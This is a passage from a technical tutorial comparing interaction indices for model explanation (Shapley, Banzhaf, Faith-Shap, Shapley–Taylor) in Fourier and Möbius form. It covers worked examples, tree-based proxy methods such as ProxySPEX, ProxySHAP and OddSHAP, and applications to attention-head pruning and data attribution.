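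Kang and colleagues derive the same Fourier formula through a binomial sum. (The first line of their derivation uses the Möbius coefficient of S instead of the larger set's, but the later lines are correct.) For a single player, the formula reduces to the odd-order rule for the Shapley value. For a pair, only even-order coefficients count, and these don't affect the Shapley values. In the running game, the pair {1,2} has a score of 4 · F({1,2}) = 8, and F({1,2,3}) has no effect.

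Grabisch and Roubens's extra requirement is a recursion. A pair's score must equal the Shapley value of the two players merged into one, minus each player's Shapley value in the game without the other. For players 1 and 3, the merged player's value is 6, player 1's value without player 3 is 2, and player 3's value without player 1 is 0. The score is therefore 6 − 2 − 0 = 4, which matches 4 · F({1,3}). The Banzhaf interaction index satisfies the same recursion with Banzhaf values.

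The Shapley interaction index is not efficient, meaning that its scores over all nonempty sets do not generally sum to f(N) − f(∅). The single-player scores are the Shapley values, which already sum to that total, so the scores of the larger sets would have to sum to zero. Tsai and colleagues cite examples in which the sum of all scores grows without limit as players are added, even though the game is bounded. The AND game is one such case. With ten players, f(N) − f(∅) = 1, but each set of s players scores 1/(11 − s), and the scores of all the nonempty sets sum to 186.

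Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, read a positive pair score as complementarity and a negative one as redundancy. They add that scores for larger sets have no comparably clear interpretation. A case study in *SPEX* illustrates the difficulty. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model answered "false" to "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. They found a negative interaction among four words (both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever") and suggest that the model may have overfitted to the classic puzzle. That is plausible, but a fourth-order derivative combines 16 outputs with alternating signs, so a negative value doesn't establish that the four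 words together lower the output. Establishing that would require adding up the lower-order terms too, or masking the four words and running the model.

### Indices whose scores add up to the total

An efficient index has a maximum order ℓ, and its scores for all nonempty sets of at most ℓ players must sum to f(N) − f(∅). It therefore assigns the effects of larger groups to smaller ones.

One solution keeps the Shapley interaction scores at order ℓ and corrects the lower orders for double counting. The resulting scores are called k-Shapley values, where k is our ℓ. For ℓ = 2, each player's score is the Shapley value minus half the sum of the player's pair scores. Player 1 in the running game gets 14/3 − (8 + 4)/2 = −4/3. Higher orders use a similar correction with Bernoulli numbers as weights, and at ℓ = n the scores equal the Möbius coefficients.

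*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the correction with a model of Californian house prices. For a house in San Francisco, longitude and latitude both have positive Shapley values. When pair scores are included, latitude's positive effect disappears, and the combination of longitude and latitude accounts for the higher price. The second explanation seems closer to what the model has learned, because latitude alone doesn't determine whether a house is in the city.

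The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed in 2020, is simpler in Möbius form. A set with fewer than ℓ players gets its own Möbius coefficient. A set with exactly ℓ players gets

Σ a(R) / C(|R|, ℓ), summed over all R ⊇ S,

so each larger AND is divided equally among its subsets of size ℓ. In the running game with ℓ = 2, the coefficient of 8 for the group of three gives 8/3 to each pair. The pair {1,2} also keeps its own 4, for a total of 20/3, and the single players get 0.

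In Fourier form, the score of a set S with fewer than ℓ players comes from the usual Möbius conversion, (−2)^|S| · Σ F(R) over all R ⊇ S. Kang and colleagues leave the scores of order ℓ as a double sum. For ℓ = 2 the sum simplifies, because the index of a pair corresponds to averaging over q with weight 2(1 − q). The pair's score is 4 · Σ F(R) · w(R) over all R that contain it, where w(R) is 1/(|R|−1) if |R| is even and 1/|R| if it is odd. For {1,2}, this again gives 4 · (2 − 1/3) = 20/3.

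The extra axiom behind this index, interaction distribution, requires that the AND of a large group not affect the scores of sets with fewer than ℓ players. Tsai and colleagues object that this leaves the lower-order scores with too little information. In their example, 11 people share a task. One person alone produces nothing, while a group of s ≥ 2 people produces s minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, because pairs sometimes fail to cooperate. Tsai and colleagues argue that a sensible explanation gives each person about 1 and each pair about −0.1. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0, because a tenth of its weight is on the case where no one else is present, and in that case two people are productive together but neither is alone.

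If the loss per pair rises to 0.2, the full group produces nothing and every Shapley–Taylor score is zero, even though groups of two to ten people all produce something. But the case against the index depends on what the explanation is for. A score of 0 is correct for a person who achieves nothing alone, and is a poor guide only to what that person adds to a larger group.

### Indices fitted to the whole function

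Tsai and colleagues start instead from the fact that the Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression. They extend this regression to interactions by choosing scores E(T), for sets T of at most ℓ players, so that the sum of E(T) over all such T ⊆ S is as close as possible to f(S). The weights on the sets S determine the index.

Equal weights give the Faith-Banzhaf index. In Fourier form, this regression needs almost no calculation. Let g be any function of order at most ℓ, with Fourier coefficients G(T). The parity functions are orthonormal, so cross terms average to zero, and Parseval's identity says that

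the average of (f(S) − g(S))² over all S equals Σ (F(T) − G(T))², summed over all T.

Above order ℓ, G(T) is zero, so those terms are F(T)² whatever g is. Up to order ℓ, each term can be made zero by choosing G(T) = F(T). The best approximation is therefore the spectrum cut off at order ℓ, and rewriting it as ANDs gives the scores:

(−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over all T ⊇ S with |T| ≤ ℓ.

(*SPEX* prints a total instead of an average on the left of the identity, without the factor 2^n this requires on the right. The best g is the same.)

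For the running game with ℓ = 2, the cut-off removes only F({1,2,3}) = −1. The constant is 2 − 2 − 2 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 1, each single player gets −2, and the pairs get 8, 4 and 4. The approximation is off by 1 on all eight sets. It gives 1 instead of 0 for the empty set and 11 instead of 12 for the full set, so the index is not efficient.

Starting from Möbius coefficients, the equivalent formula is

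a(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−|S|) · Σ C(|R|−|S|−1, ℓ−|S|) · a(R) / 2^(|R|−|S|), summed over all R ⊃ S with |R| > ℓ.

Faith-Banzhaf scores at the maximum order ℓ equal the Banzhaf interaction index, but scores at lower orders depend on ℓ. In the running game, player 1's score is 4 for ℓ = 1, −2 for ℓ = 2 and 0 for ℓ = 3, while the coefficient F({1}) is −2 for every ℓ. A Faith-Banzhaf score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing ℓ.

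Faith-Shap uses the regression weights that give the Shapley value for ℓ = 1. The fit must be exact for the empty and full sets, which makes the index efficient. The weight of any other set S is proportional to 1/C(n−2, |S|−1). With 20 players, a set of one player has 48,620 times the weight of a set of ten. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index from this kind of regression that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Its formula is

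a(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−|S|) · |S|/(ℓ+|S|) · C(ℓ,|S|) · Σ a(R) · C(|R|−1, ℓ) / C(|R|+ℓ−1, ℓ+|S|),

with the sum over all R ⊃ S that have more than ℓ players. For a Fourier version, Kang and colleagues replace each Möbius coefficient with its Fourier form.

Removing a high-order term in Faith-Shap changes the best values of the lower-order coefficients, because the parity functions are not orthogonal under the unequal weights. In the running game with ℓ = 2, the Faith-Shap approximation drops F({1,2,3}) = −1 and adds a third of it to each first-order coefficient, which changes them from −2, −2 and −1 to −7/3, −7/3 and −4/3. The approximation is exact for the empty and full sets and off by 4/3 on the other six sets. Its squared errors sum to 32/3, compared with 8 for a plain cut-off.

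For the sets of order ℓ, Faith-Shap is again an average of derivatives. With four players, a pair has two possible companions, and the indices distribute the weight over contexts as follows:

| Score of a pair, ℓ = 2 | No companion | One companion | Both companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction, Faith-Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | 2/5 | 3/10 |
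| Shapley–Taylor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Faith-Shap lies between the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices in how much it counts higher-order coefficients. Its weight on q is proportional to q(1 − q), so its score for a pair is 12 · Σ F(R)/(|R|²−1) over all R of even size that contain the pair. A fourth-order coefficient therefore counts 1/5 as much as the pair's own coefficient, compared with 1/3 as much in the Shapley interaction index and not at all in the Banzhaf interaction index.

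In the task for 11 people, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, and Faith-Banzhaf gives 1.08 and −0.113. Both are close to the intended 1 and −0.1. The example suits these indices, because the output is an exact sum of single and pair effects except when one person works alone, and a good fit will recover such a sum. In a second example, about a family building wind turbines, the indices disagree even on the sign of the pair effect. It is 0.07 for Faith-Shap and 0.09 for both Banzhaf indices, but −0.12 for the Shapley interaction index and −0.29 for Shapley–Taylor. (Tsai and colleagues write that only the two Banzhaf indices capture the positive effect, but their own table gives Faith-Shap a positive score as well.)

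Kang and colleagues measured how well second-order indices predict real models' outputs under uniformly random masks. For film reviews of 16 to 31 words, the share of variance predicted was 0.93 for Faith-Banzhaf, 0.89 for Faith-Shap and 0.46 for Shapley–Taylor. For short question-answering contexts of 8 to 15 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf reached 0.63, while Faith-Shap scored −19.14, far worse than always predicting the average output. Some of this gap may be sampling error. Part of it follows from how the indices are defined, since Faith-Banzhaf minimizes exactly the error used in this comparison, while Faith-Shap gives most of its weight to masks that keep almost all or almost none of the input.

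In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues also object that Faith-Shap scores depend on ℓ, even for sets of the highest order reported. A pair's score therefore changes when the analyst decides to report triples too. The pair's Shapley interaction score stays fixed, and k-Shapley values build on it step by step. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that the Shapley interaction index solves its own weighted regression for single players and pairs, and they conjecture the same for higher orders. Tsai and colleagues argue that the dependence on ℓ is necessary because an efficient index must divide the total among the available sets. This explains why some scores have to change with ℓ, but k-Shapley values are also efficient, even though they build on fixed scores.

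None of these indices recovers the interactions above order ℓ. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that Faith-Shap of order ℓ can be used to answer every question about a class of functions only if the functions contain no interactions above that order.

### The running game under each index

The table gives the scores for ℓ = 2. The last column is the sum of the single and pair scores, without any constant.

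| Index | Players 1, 2, 3 | Pairs {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction | 4, 4, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | 26 |
| Shapley interaction | 14/3, 14/3, 8/3 | 8, 4, 4 | 28 |
| k-Shapley values | −4/3, −4/3, −4/3 | 8, 4, 4 | 12 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0, 0, 0 | 20/3, 8/3, 8/3 | 12 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (constant 1) | −2, −2, −2 | 8, 4, 4 | 10 |
| Faith-Shap | −4/3, −4/3, −4/3 | 8, 4, 4 | 12 |

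Only the k-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap sum to f(N) − f(∅) = 12. Faith-Banzhaf reaches 11 if its constant is included.

Most of the pair scores are the same across indices because the game has only three players. Only one other player can join each pair, so any index that treats small and large contexts symmetrically averages the same two derivatives with equal weight. Shapley–Taylor gives the empty context twice the weight of the other, so its scores differ. With a fourth player, the pair scores of Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index can differ too.

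A player with a negative single score can still contribute positively overall. In the Faith-Shap row, player 1 scores −4/3 alone but belongs to pairs that score 8 and 4. Splitting each pair score equally between its two members gives player 1 a total of −4/3 + 6 = 14/3, which is its Shapley value. For ℓ = 2, this split recovers the Shapley values in any game for all three efficient indices, and the Banzhaf values for Faith-Banzhaf. The split is also a quick check on an implementation, and a reason to show single scores from these indices only alongside the pair scores.

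### Redundancy

The OR game has value 1 when at least one of its two players is present. Its Möbius coefficients are 1 for each player and −1 for the pair, so each player's Shapley value is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Its Fourier coefficients are 3/4 for the empty set and −1/4 for the other three sets. The pair interaction is therefore 4 · (−1/4) = −1, and all the indices above agree on it because the empty set is the only context for the pair. For the AND game, the pair interaction is +1. OR minus AND is the XOR game, whose Shapley values are zero, so OR and AND have the same Shapley values.

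Now let the players be two attention heads that back each other up, with an output of 1 if the model answers correctly. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so ablating the heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The Shapley values of 1/2 show that both do, but they also suggest that removing one head would halve performance. Together with the interaction of −1, they show that performance drops only when both heads are removed, so one can prune either head but not both.

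Butler and colleagues used their attention-head game to test whether interactions help with pruning. On held-out questions, in early, middle and late layers, keeping the heads that *ProxySPEX* selected gave higher accuracy than keeping those selected by a linear model without interactions or the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions also made up a larger share of the spectral energy (the sum of squared coefficients) in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Squaring removes the sign, so this result alone doesn't distinguish backup heads from heads that need each other.

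A negative pair score doesn't identify the mechanism either. Two heads that always do the same work produce the same OR game as a main head and a spare that activates only when the main head is missing. An upper limit on f can also make the score negative. If accuracy is already near its maximum, two heads with unrelated functions can have a negative interaction because little is left to gain.

With input features, redundancy can also come from the data. Enouen and Liu define f as the model's average output over plausible values of the missing inputs, given the ones that are kept. Suppose a model adds two inputs that are always equal and average zero, and that both equal 1 in the case being explained. Knowing either input reveals the other, so f is 2 with one or both present and 0 with neither. The pair interaction is −2, although the model has no interaction term.

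The rule that a negative interaction means redundancy also assumes that the players raise the output. If f is 1 minus the OR, the players are just as redundant, but the interaction is +1. Tsai and colleagues found a possible case in a BERT sentiment classifier. In a review that begins "Truly appalling waste of space", the words "appalling" and "waste" have a positive interaction of 0.357 even though the prediction is negative. Presumably either word is enough to signal a bad review, so the second lowers the score by less than it would alone.

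The redundancy is sometimes easy to recognize. When a vision-language model described a picture as a dog playing with a basketball, *SPEX* found negative interactions between different parts of the dog and positive ones between the dog and the ball. When the players were training images, Butler and colleagues found redundancy among images that looked very similar.

A game with a lot of redundancy may be easier to write as a sum of ORs than as a sum of ANDs. Butler and colleagues derive the weight of the OR of a nonempty set T as −(−2)^|T| · Σ (−1)^|R| · F(R) over all R ⊇ T. Except for the minus sign in front, this is the Möbius coefficient of the game written as a function of which players are removed, because an OR is 0 only when all its members are removed. In this form the OR game has one term instead of three, but the running game has seven instead of two.

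### How many scores one coefficient affects

Without a spectrum, a program that considers every possible interaction in a 200-word text has to go through 19,900 pairs and about 2.5 billion groups of five. Estimating each index separately also takes many model evaluations. To reach a fixed accuracy for the pair scores of 15-word reviews, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 evaluations for Faith-Shap, 2,780 for Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. With a stored spectrum, all three indices can be computed from the same set of model runs.

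The number of nonzero scores depends on the index. One Fourier coefficient of order d affects the Möbius coefficients of all 2^d subsets of its set. For d = 5, there are 32:

- In the Banzhaf interaction index, the coefficient affects only the score of its own set.
- In the Shapley interaction index, it affects 16 scores, those of the group of five, its ten triples and its five single players.
- In Shapley–Taylor with ℓ = 2, it affects 15, the ten pairs and the five single players.
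- In Faith-Banzhaf with ℓ = 2, it affects none, since the cut-off discards it.

The 114 or so coefficients that *SPEX* found for a medium-length film review give the same number of nonzero Banzhaf interaction scores. If every coefficient had order five, the Möbius form could have up to about 3,600 terms, which is easy for a computer to handle but hard for a person to read. At higher orders, computation also becomes difficult, because a single parity function of 20 players expands into 1,048,576 ANDs.

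The expansion is an upper limit because terms from different coefficients can cancel, as they do in the running example, which has two ANDs. The Banzhaf interaction index is the less compact form in that game. It gives every set a nonzero score, because it is sparse only when the Fourier spectrum is sparse. For a game that is a sum of a few ANDs, such as a model that responds only to complete phrases, the Möbius coefficients give the shorter list.

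A program can compute the Möbius coefficient of one group without computing the full expansion. For a pair, it is 4 times the sum of the stored Fourier coefficients whose sets contain both players, so one pass through the list is enough.

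## How are coefficients obtained from trees and regressions fitted to model outputs?

The formulas so far start from a stored list of coefficients. If those coefficients come from a proxy, a fast model fitted to f's outputs under random masks, the proxy must predict f well and be simple enough that we can calculate its coefficients exactly.

In a decision tree, each split separates the masks that contain a certain player from those that don't, and each leaf holds a predicted output. Gradient boosting improves the predictions by adding up hundreds or thousands of trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.

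### The spectrum of a decision tree

Suppose a tree t splits first on player i, with one subtree for masks without i and another for masks with i. As before, (1 − χ_i)/2 is 1 when i is present and 0 when i is absent. For (1 + χ_i)/2 it is the other way round, so

t = (1 + χ_i)/2 · t_absent + (1 − χ_i)/2 · t_present.

Collecting terms gives

t = (t_absent + t_present)/2 + χ_i · (t_absent − t_present)/2.

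Gorji and colleagues use this identity to compute the spectrum from the leaves upward, and they credit the idea to work by Kushilevitz and Mansour from the early 1990s:

1. A leaf with value c has one coefficient, F(∅) = c.
2. At a split on player i, list every set that has a coefficient in either subtree. If a set appears in only one of them, its coefficient in the other is 0.
3. Give each listed set the average of its two coefficients.
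4. Give the same set with i added half the difference, absent minus present.

The transform is linear, so the spectrum of an ensemble is the sum of the spectra of its trees.

For example, we can fit a tree with two splits to the running game, where f({1,2}) = 4, f({1,2,3}) = 12 and all other values are 0. The tree splits on player 1 and then, for masks that contain player 1, on player 2. The leaf for masks with both players covers {1,2} and {1,2,3}, so its best value is the average of 4 and 12, which is 8. The other two leaves have the value 0.

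The lower split has leaves 0 (player 2 absent) and 8 (player 2 present), so its coefficients are F(∅) = 4 and F({2}) = (0 − 8)/2 = −4. At the upper split, the "player 1 absent" subtree is a leaf with value 0, and the "player 1 present" subtree is the lower split. Averaging the coefficients of these two subtrees gives F(∅) = 2 and F({2}) = −2, and taking half their differences (absent minus present) gives F({1}) = −2 and F({1,2}) = 2.

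The running game has these same four coefficients and four more, for the sets that contain player 3. The tree's Shapley values are therefore 4, 4 and 0 instead of the game's 14/3, 14/3 and 8/3. If we replace the leaf of 8 with a split on player 3 whose leaves are 4 and 12, the tree becomes exact and the recursion gives all eight coefficients.

The pseudocode in Butler et al. subtracts the right child from the left, which is correct if the left branch is for absent players. If the left branch is for present players instead, every odd-order coefficient has the wrong sign.

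### How many coefficients a tree can have

Each split at most doubles the combined number of sets in its two subtrees. Adding one level of depth can therefore quadruple the count, so a tree of depth d has at most 4^d coefficients and an ensemble of M trees has at most M · 4^d. Papers usually write this as O(T4^d), where T is the number of trees. The bound does not depend on the number of players, and no coefficient has an order above d.

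The bound is somewhat loose. Both subtrees always include the empty set, so the exact maximum for one tree is (4^d + 2)/3, or 342 instead of 1,024 at depth five. Unbalanced trees have even fewer coefficients, because a leaf at depth d adds at most 2^d of them. But ensembles can be large, and the bound is about 5 million for 5,000 trees of depth five, one of the settings Butler and colleagues tried.

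### From trees to a short list

*ProxySPEX*, the method of Butler and colleagues, starts with masks that keep each player with probability 1/2. Their main tests used between 2 and 8 times n · log₂(n) masks, or roughly 5,000 to 20,000 for a 300-word review. They fit boosted trees to the outputs, choose the number and depth of the trees by cross-validation, and extract the spectrum with the recursion above.

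They then keep only the largest coefficients. Because the parity functions are orthonormal, this is the best choice of that many terms from the proxy's spectrum for predicting the proxy's outputs on random masks. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, about 200 coefficients predicted the model's outputs as well as the full list.

A good fit on random masks can still miss part of the Shapley values. The four largest coefficients of the running game happen to be those of the two-split tree, so keeping only those four gives player 3 a score of 0 and reduces the total from 12 to 8.

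In an optional last step, Butler and colleagues regress the recorded outputs on the remaining parity functions and use the new coefficients if they lower the cross-validation error. This can correct coefficients that the trees estimated poorly, but it can't recover a set that the trees missed or the cut removed.

Trees suit this task because a large high-order coefficient in a tree tends to come with large coefficients for its subsets. A leaf with value c at depth d is c times a product of d factors of the form (1 ± χ_i)/2, so it adds a coefficient of size |c|/2^d to every subset of the players on its path. Butler and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, using *SPEX* to get accurate spectra for reviews and captioned images. When a set had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of its subsets with one player fewer did too.

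By exploiting this structure, *ProxySPEX* predicted as well as *SPEX* with about a tenth of the model runs. Total time fell less, by a factor of about three for a small sentiment model and five for CLIP, a larger model that compares images with text.

Boosted trees do worse on functions without the pattern. Butler and colleagues built a synthetic function from ten random groups of five players with no lower-order terms, and the trees fitted it poorly. With the XOR of two players, for example, splitting on either player alone leaves an average of 1/2 in both branches. Neither split reduces the error, so an algorithm that picks one split at a time has no basis for choosing the first one.

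### Two uses of the converted coefficients

Butler and colleagues applied the method to training data and to attention heads. In the first study, the players were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. For a network trained only on the images in S, the value f(S) was the margin on one test image, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. They reused margins that Ilyas and colleagues had recorded for 300,000 networks, each trained on half of the images. That gives only 0.38 · n · log₂(n) masks, far fewer per player than in the language tests.

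They chose 60 test images, six from each class, and converted each spectrum to Möbius coefficients. If two training images have the same class as the test image, a large positive coefficient counts as synergy and a large negative one as redundancy. If at least one of the two has a different class, the signs are reversed, because images from other classes tend to lower the margin. They found redundancy among similar images, as well as synergistic pairs whose images often seemed to complement each other.

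The evidence for this is visual inspection of the selected images, and there were exceptions. For one picture of a frog, the top "synergistic" pair consisted of two redundant bird images. Butler and colleagues attribute this to strong higher-order interactions involving the birds. The choice of index probably contributes too, since a pair's Möbius coefficient describes a network trained on only those two images, while every recorded network was trained on 25,000. The Banzhaf interaction score, 4 · F({i,j}), describes the pair's effect within training sets of about that size and leaves out the higher-order coefficients.

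In the second study, the players were the attention heads in three consecutive layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 32 heads per layer, so n = 96. Butler and colleagues studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately. They used 120 of MMLU's 231 US history questions to compute f and the other 111 for testing, and evaluated 5,000 random masks for each group of layers. Each evaluation took about 1.7 seconds on an H100 GPU, or roughly two and a half hours per group.

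Pruning the model meant finding the best set of heads of a given size. The spectrum was converted to Möbius form, and each group was given a variable that equals 1 only if all its members are kept. This turned the search into an integer linear program that standard software can solve. The advantage described earlier over a linear model and random selection held at every size tested. With 111 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 4.7 percentage points, so the consistent direction of the results is more informative than the gap at any one size.

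After zeroing the removed heads, Butler and colleagues multiply the output of the remaining heads in each layer by 32 divided by the number of heads kept in that layer. The effect of one head then depends on how many others in its layer are kept, which can itself create interactions within a layer. The rescaling doesn't obviously explain why such interactions were stronger in deeper layers, because they applied it in the same way to all three groups of layers.

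### Scores directly from the leaves

We can compute interaction indices without first computing the spectrum. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which computes the indices from the leaves of the trees.

A leaf with value c applies to a mask if every player in a set P is present and every player in a set A is absent. The tree is the sum of its leaves, so the score of a set S is the sum of its scores for the individual leaves. If S contains a player in neither P nor A, its score for the leaf is 0. Otherwise, the leaf's discrete derivative with respect to S is c · (−1)^|S∩A| when the players of P outside S are present and the players of A outside S are absent, and 0 in all other contexts.

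Let p be the number of players in P∖S and b the number in A∖S. If every player outside S is present with probability q, the derivative averages c · (−1)^|S∩A| · q^p · (1 − q)^b. The Banzhaf interaction index uses q = 1/2, which gives

c · (−1)^|S∩A| / 2^(p+b).

The Shapley interaction index averages over all q from 0 to 1, which gives

c · (−1)^|S∩A| / [(p + b + 1) · C(p+b, p)].

Thies and colleagues derive the same formulas from the Möbius coefficients of a leaf, and the Shapley version comes from earlier work by Zern and colleagues. The derivation by Thies and colleagues covers any index that is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients, and they also give closed forms for Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf.

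The three-split tree for the running game has two leaves with nonzero values. The first has value 4 and is reached when players 1 and 2 are present and player 3 is absent. The second has value 12 and is reached when all three are present. Player 3 gets −4/3 from the first leaf and 12/3 = 4 from the second, for a total of 8/3. Player 1 gets 4/(3 · 2) = 2/3 from the first and 4 from the second, for a total of 14/3. These totals are the correct Shapley values.

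This takes less computation than extracting a spectrum when the trees are deep and only low-order scores are needed. A leaf at depth d affects C(d, 2) pairs but expands into 2^d parity functions. At depth 20, that is 190 pairs compared with 1,048,576 parity functions. The advantage shrinks when scores of every order are needed, because a balanced tree has 2^d leaves with 2^d subsets each, which again makes 4^d in total. Thies and colleagues measured extraction times orders of magnitude shorter than with the Fourier recursion.

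The leaf formulas are exact for the trees, but the trees only approximate f. By linearity, the error in a score is the score of the residual game, which is f minus the trees' output. ProxySHAP can estimate this error from the recorded outputs with a weighted average that uses every mask for every score. Adding the estimate makes the result exact once all 2^n masks are available, but with fewer masks it also adds noise. For masks drawn evenly across sizes, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance bound for a group of s ≥ 2 players grows as n^(s−1) divided by the number of masks. For single players, it grows only as log n. The proof assumes that the residual game does not depend on the masks, but ProxySHAP also fits the trees to those masks, so the bounds are only a guide. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of masks is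 much larger than n^(k−1), where k is the highest order of interest.

Their benchmark covers 54 tabular, image, text and graph datasets. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ at both small and large budgets, often by orders of magnitude. In many tabular games the explained model was itself a boosted-tree ensemble, which favours a tree proxy, but Thies and colleagues report that the advantage also holds for transformers and graph networks. A simpler proxy, a linear regression on AND functions whose fitted weights are Möbius coefficients, was competitive and sometimes better. It becomes impractical in larger games, since 100 players already form 166,750 groups of up to three.

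The CLIP experiments covered 200 image-caption pairs with about 60 to 72 players each and used Faith-Banzhaf scores of order two. No exact scores were available, so the explanations were evaluated by removing or inserting players in the order they suggested and measuring how the output changed. ProxySHAP without the correction did better than ProxySPEX and an existing regression method. ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP with the correction both took about ten times as long, and the correction didn't improve the results.

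### A regression that preserves the Shapley values

OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses trees only to choose which coefficients to estimate. It then estimates them with a regression, in three stages:

1. Draw masks in pairs, each set S together with its complement N∖S, and run the model on both.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs, extract the spectrum, and select the largest coefficients of odd order 3 and above. The number of selected coefficients plus the n single players is about a tenth of the number of masks.
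3. Fit a constant, the single players and the selected sets to the outputs, and convert the result with the odd-order formula for the Shapley value.

The pairs separate the odd part of f from the even part. Half the difference between the outputs on S and N∖S is the odd part at S, so the regression can use these differences as data, with one row per pair. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that with paired masks and equal weights for S and its complement, a regression on both parts splits into two independent regressions. This explains why pairing had long helped other Shapley estimators. Pairing leaves only m/2 rows from m masks, but in their tests paired masks were always more accurate than unpaired ones.

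The regression fits a function g to f by minimizing squared error under the Faith-Shap weights, which are proportional to 1/C(n−2, |S|−1). As in Faith-Shap, g must match f exactly on the empty and full sets. These constraints fix the constant at (f(N) + f(∅))/2 and the sum of the odd-order coefficients at (f(∅) − f(N))/2. In the running game, these values are 6 and −6. The constant exceeds F(∅) = 2 because it also includes the three pair coefficients that the regression leaves out.

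They prove that the best g has exactly the same Shapley values as f. The theorem requires these particular weights, an exact match on the empty and full sets, a basis that includes the constant and every single-player term, and a sum over all masks. It does not require f to be sparse or the selected sets to be the important ones.

The proof uses a 1988 result by Charnes and colleagues that the best fit with only a constant and single players has the Shapley values as the players' coefficients. A weighted least-squares fit is a projection. Projecting f onto the larger family of functions and then onto the smaller one gives the same result as projecting it directly onto the smaller one. So f and g have the same best additive fit and the same Shapley values.

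In the running game, the regression weights single players and pairs equally. An additive g with weights x₁, x₂ and x₃ that sum to 12 has errors of x₁, x₂ and x₃ on the single players and (up to sign) 8 − x₃, 12 − x₂ and 12 − x₁ on the pairs. The sum of squared errors is smallest at the Shapley values 14/3, 14/3 and 8/3, even though g has no term for {1,2,3}. An ordinary regression over all eight masks with the same terms, no constraints and equal weights gives the Banzhaf values 4, 4 and 2 instead. The optional refit in *ProxySPEX* is also an ordinary regression, so its Shapley values are right only if the list includes the higher-order sets that matter.

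Although additive terms are enough in theory, including the selected interactions helps in practice because the regression is fitted to only a sample of the masks, and any interaction left out acts as noise in the other coefficients. With 10,000 masks, including interactions reduced the error at least sixfold on every value function, and 62-fold on one. Including too many led to overfitting.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on eight value functions with 14 to 101 players and 30 predictions each. The table gives mean squared errors of the Shapley values for five of these functions, with about 100 masks per player. LeverageSHAP is the same kind of regression without interactions, and RegressionMSR adds a residual correction to the trees.

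| Value function (players) | Trees alone | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, text (14) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| ViT16, images (16) | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cancer, tabular (30) | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| NHANES, tabular (79) | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
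| Crime, tabular (101) | 5.3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight value functions, 1.5 compared with 2.6 for RegressionMSR. But the six on which it clearly beat RegressionMSR all come from boosted-tree models, whose interactions are easy for a tree proxy to find. RegressionMSR was slightly better on the two from neural networks. Those two were also among the three games with the fewest players, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of model type from that of the number of players.

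A method based on fractional factorial designs fixes the masks in advance and assumes no interactions of order five or higher. It beat OddSHAP on most of the tree models at equal budgets. Its error on the Cancer data was 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. It did much worse on the neural networks because they have substantial high-order interactions.

### Comparing the three methods

| | *ProxySPEX* | ProxySHAP | OddSHAP |
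|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | A short list of Fourier coefficients | Scores for a chosen index | Shapley values |
| Exact when | The trees match f and the cut removes only zeros | The trees match f, or the correction uses all masks | The regression uses all masks, or its terms can represent the odd part of f and the masks determine them |
| Main cost after the model runs | Up to 4^d coefficients per tree | C(d, s) updates per leaf for groups of size s; the correction goes through every group and every mask | A regression whose time grows with the cube of the number of masks |

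For Shapley values alone, OddSHAP has the strongest guarantee, but it needs at least ten masks per player. With fewer, it returns the Shapley values of the trees. Beyond about 10,000 masks, the regression becomes the slowest part of the calculation, and Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions. The regression's running time hardly matters if a single model run takes a second or more.

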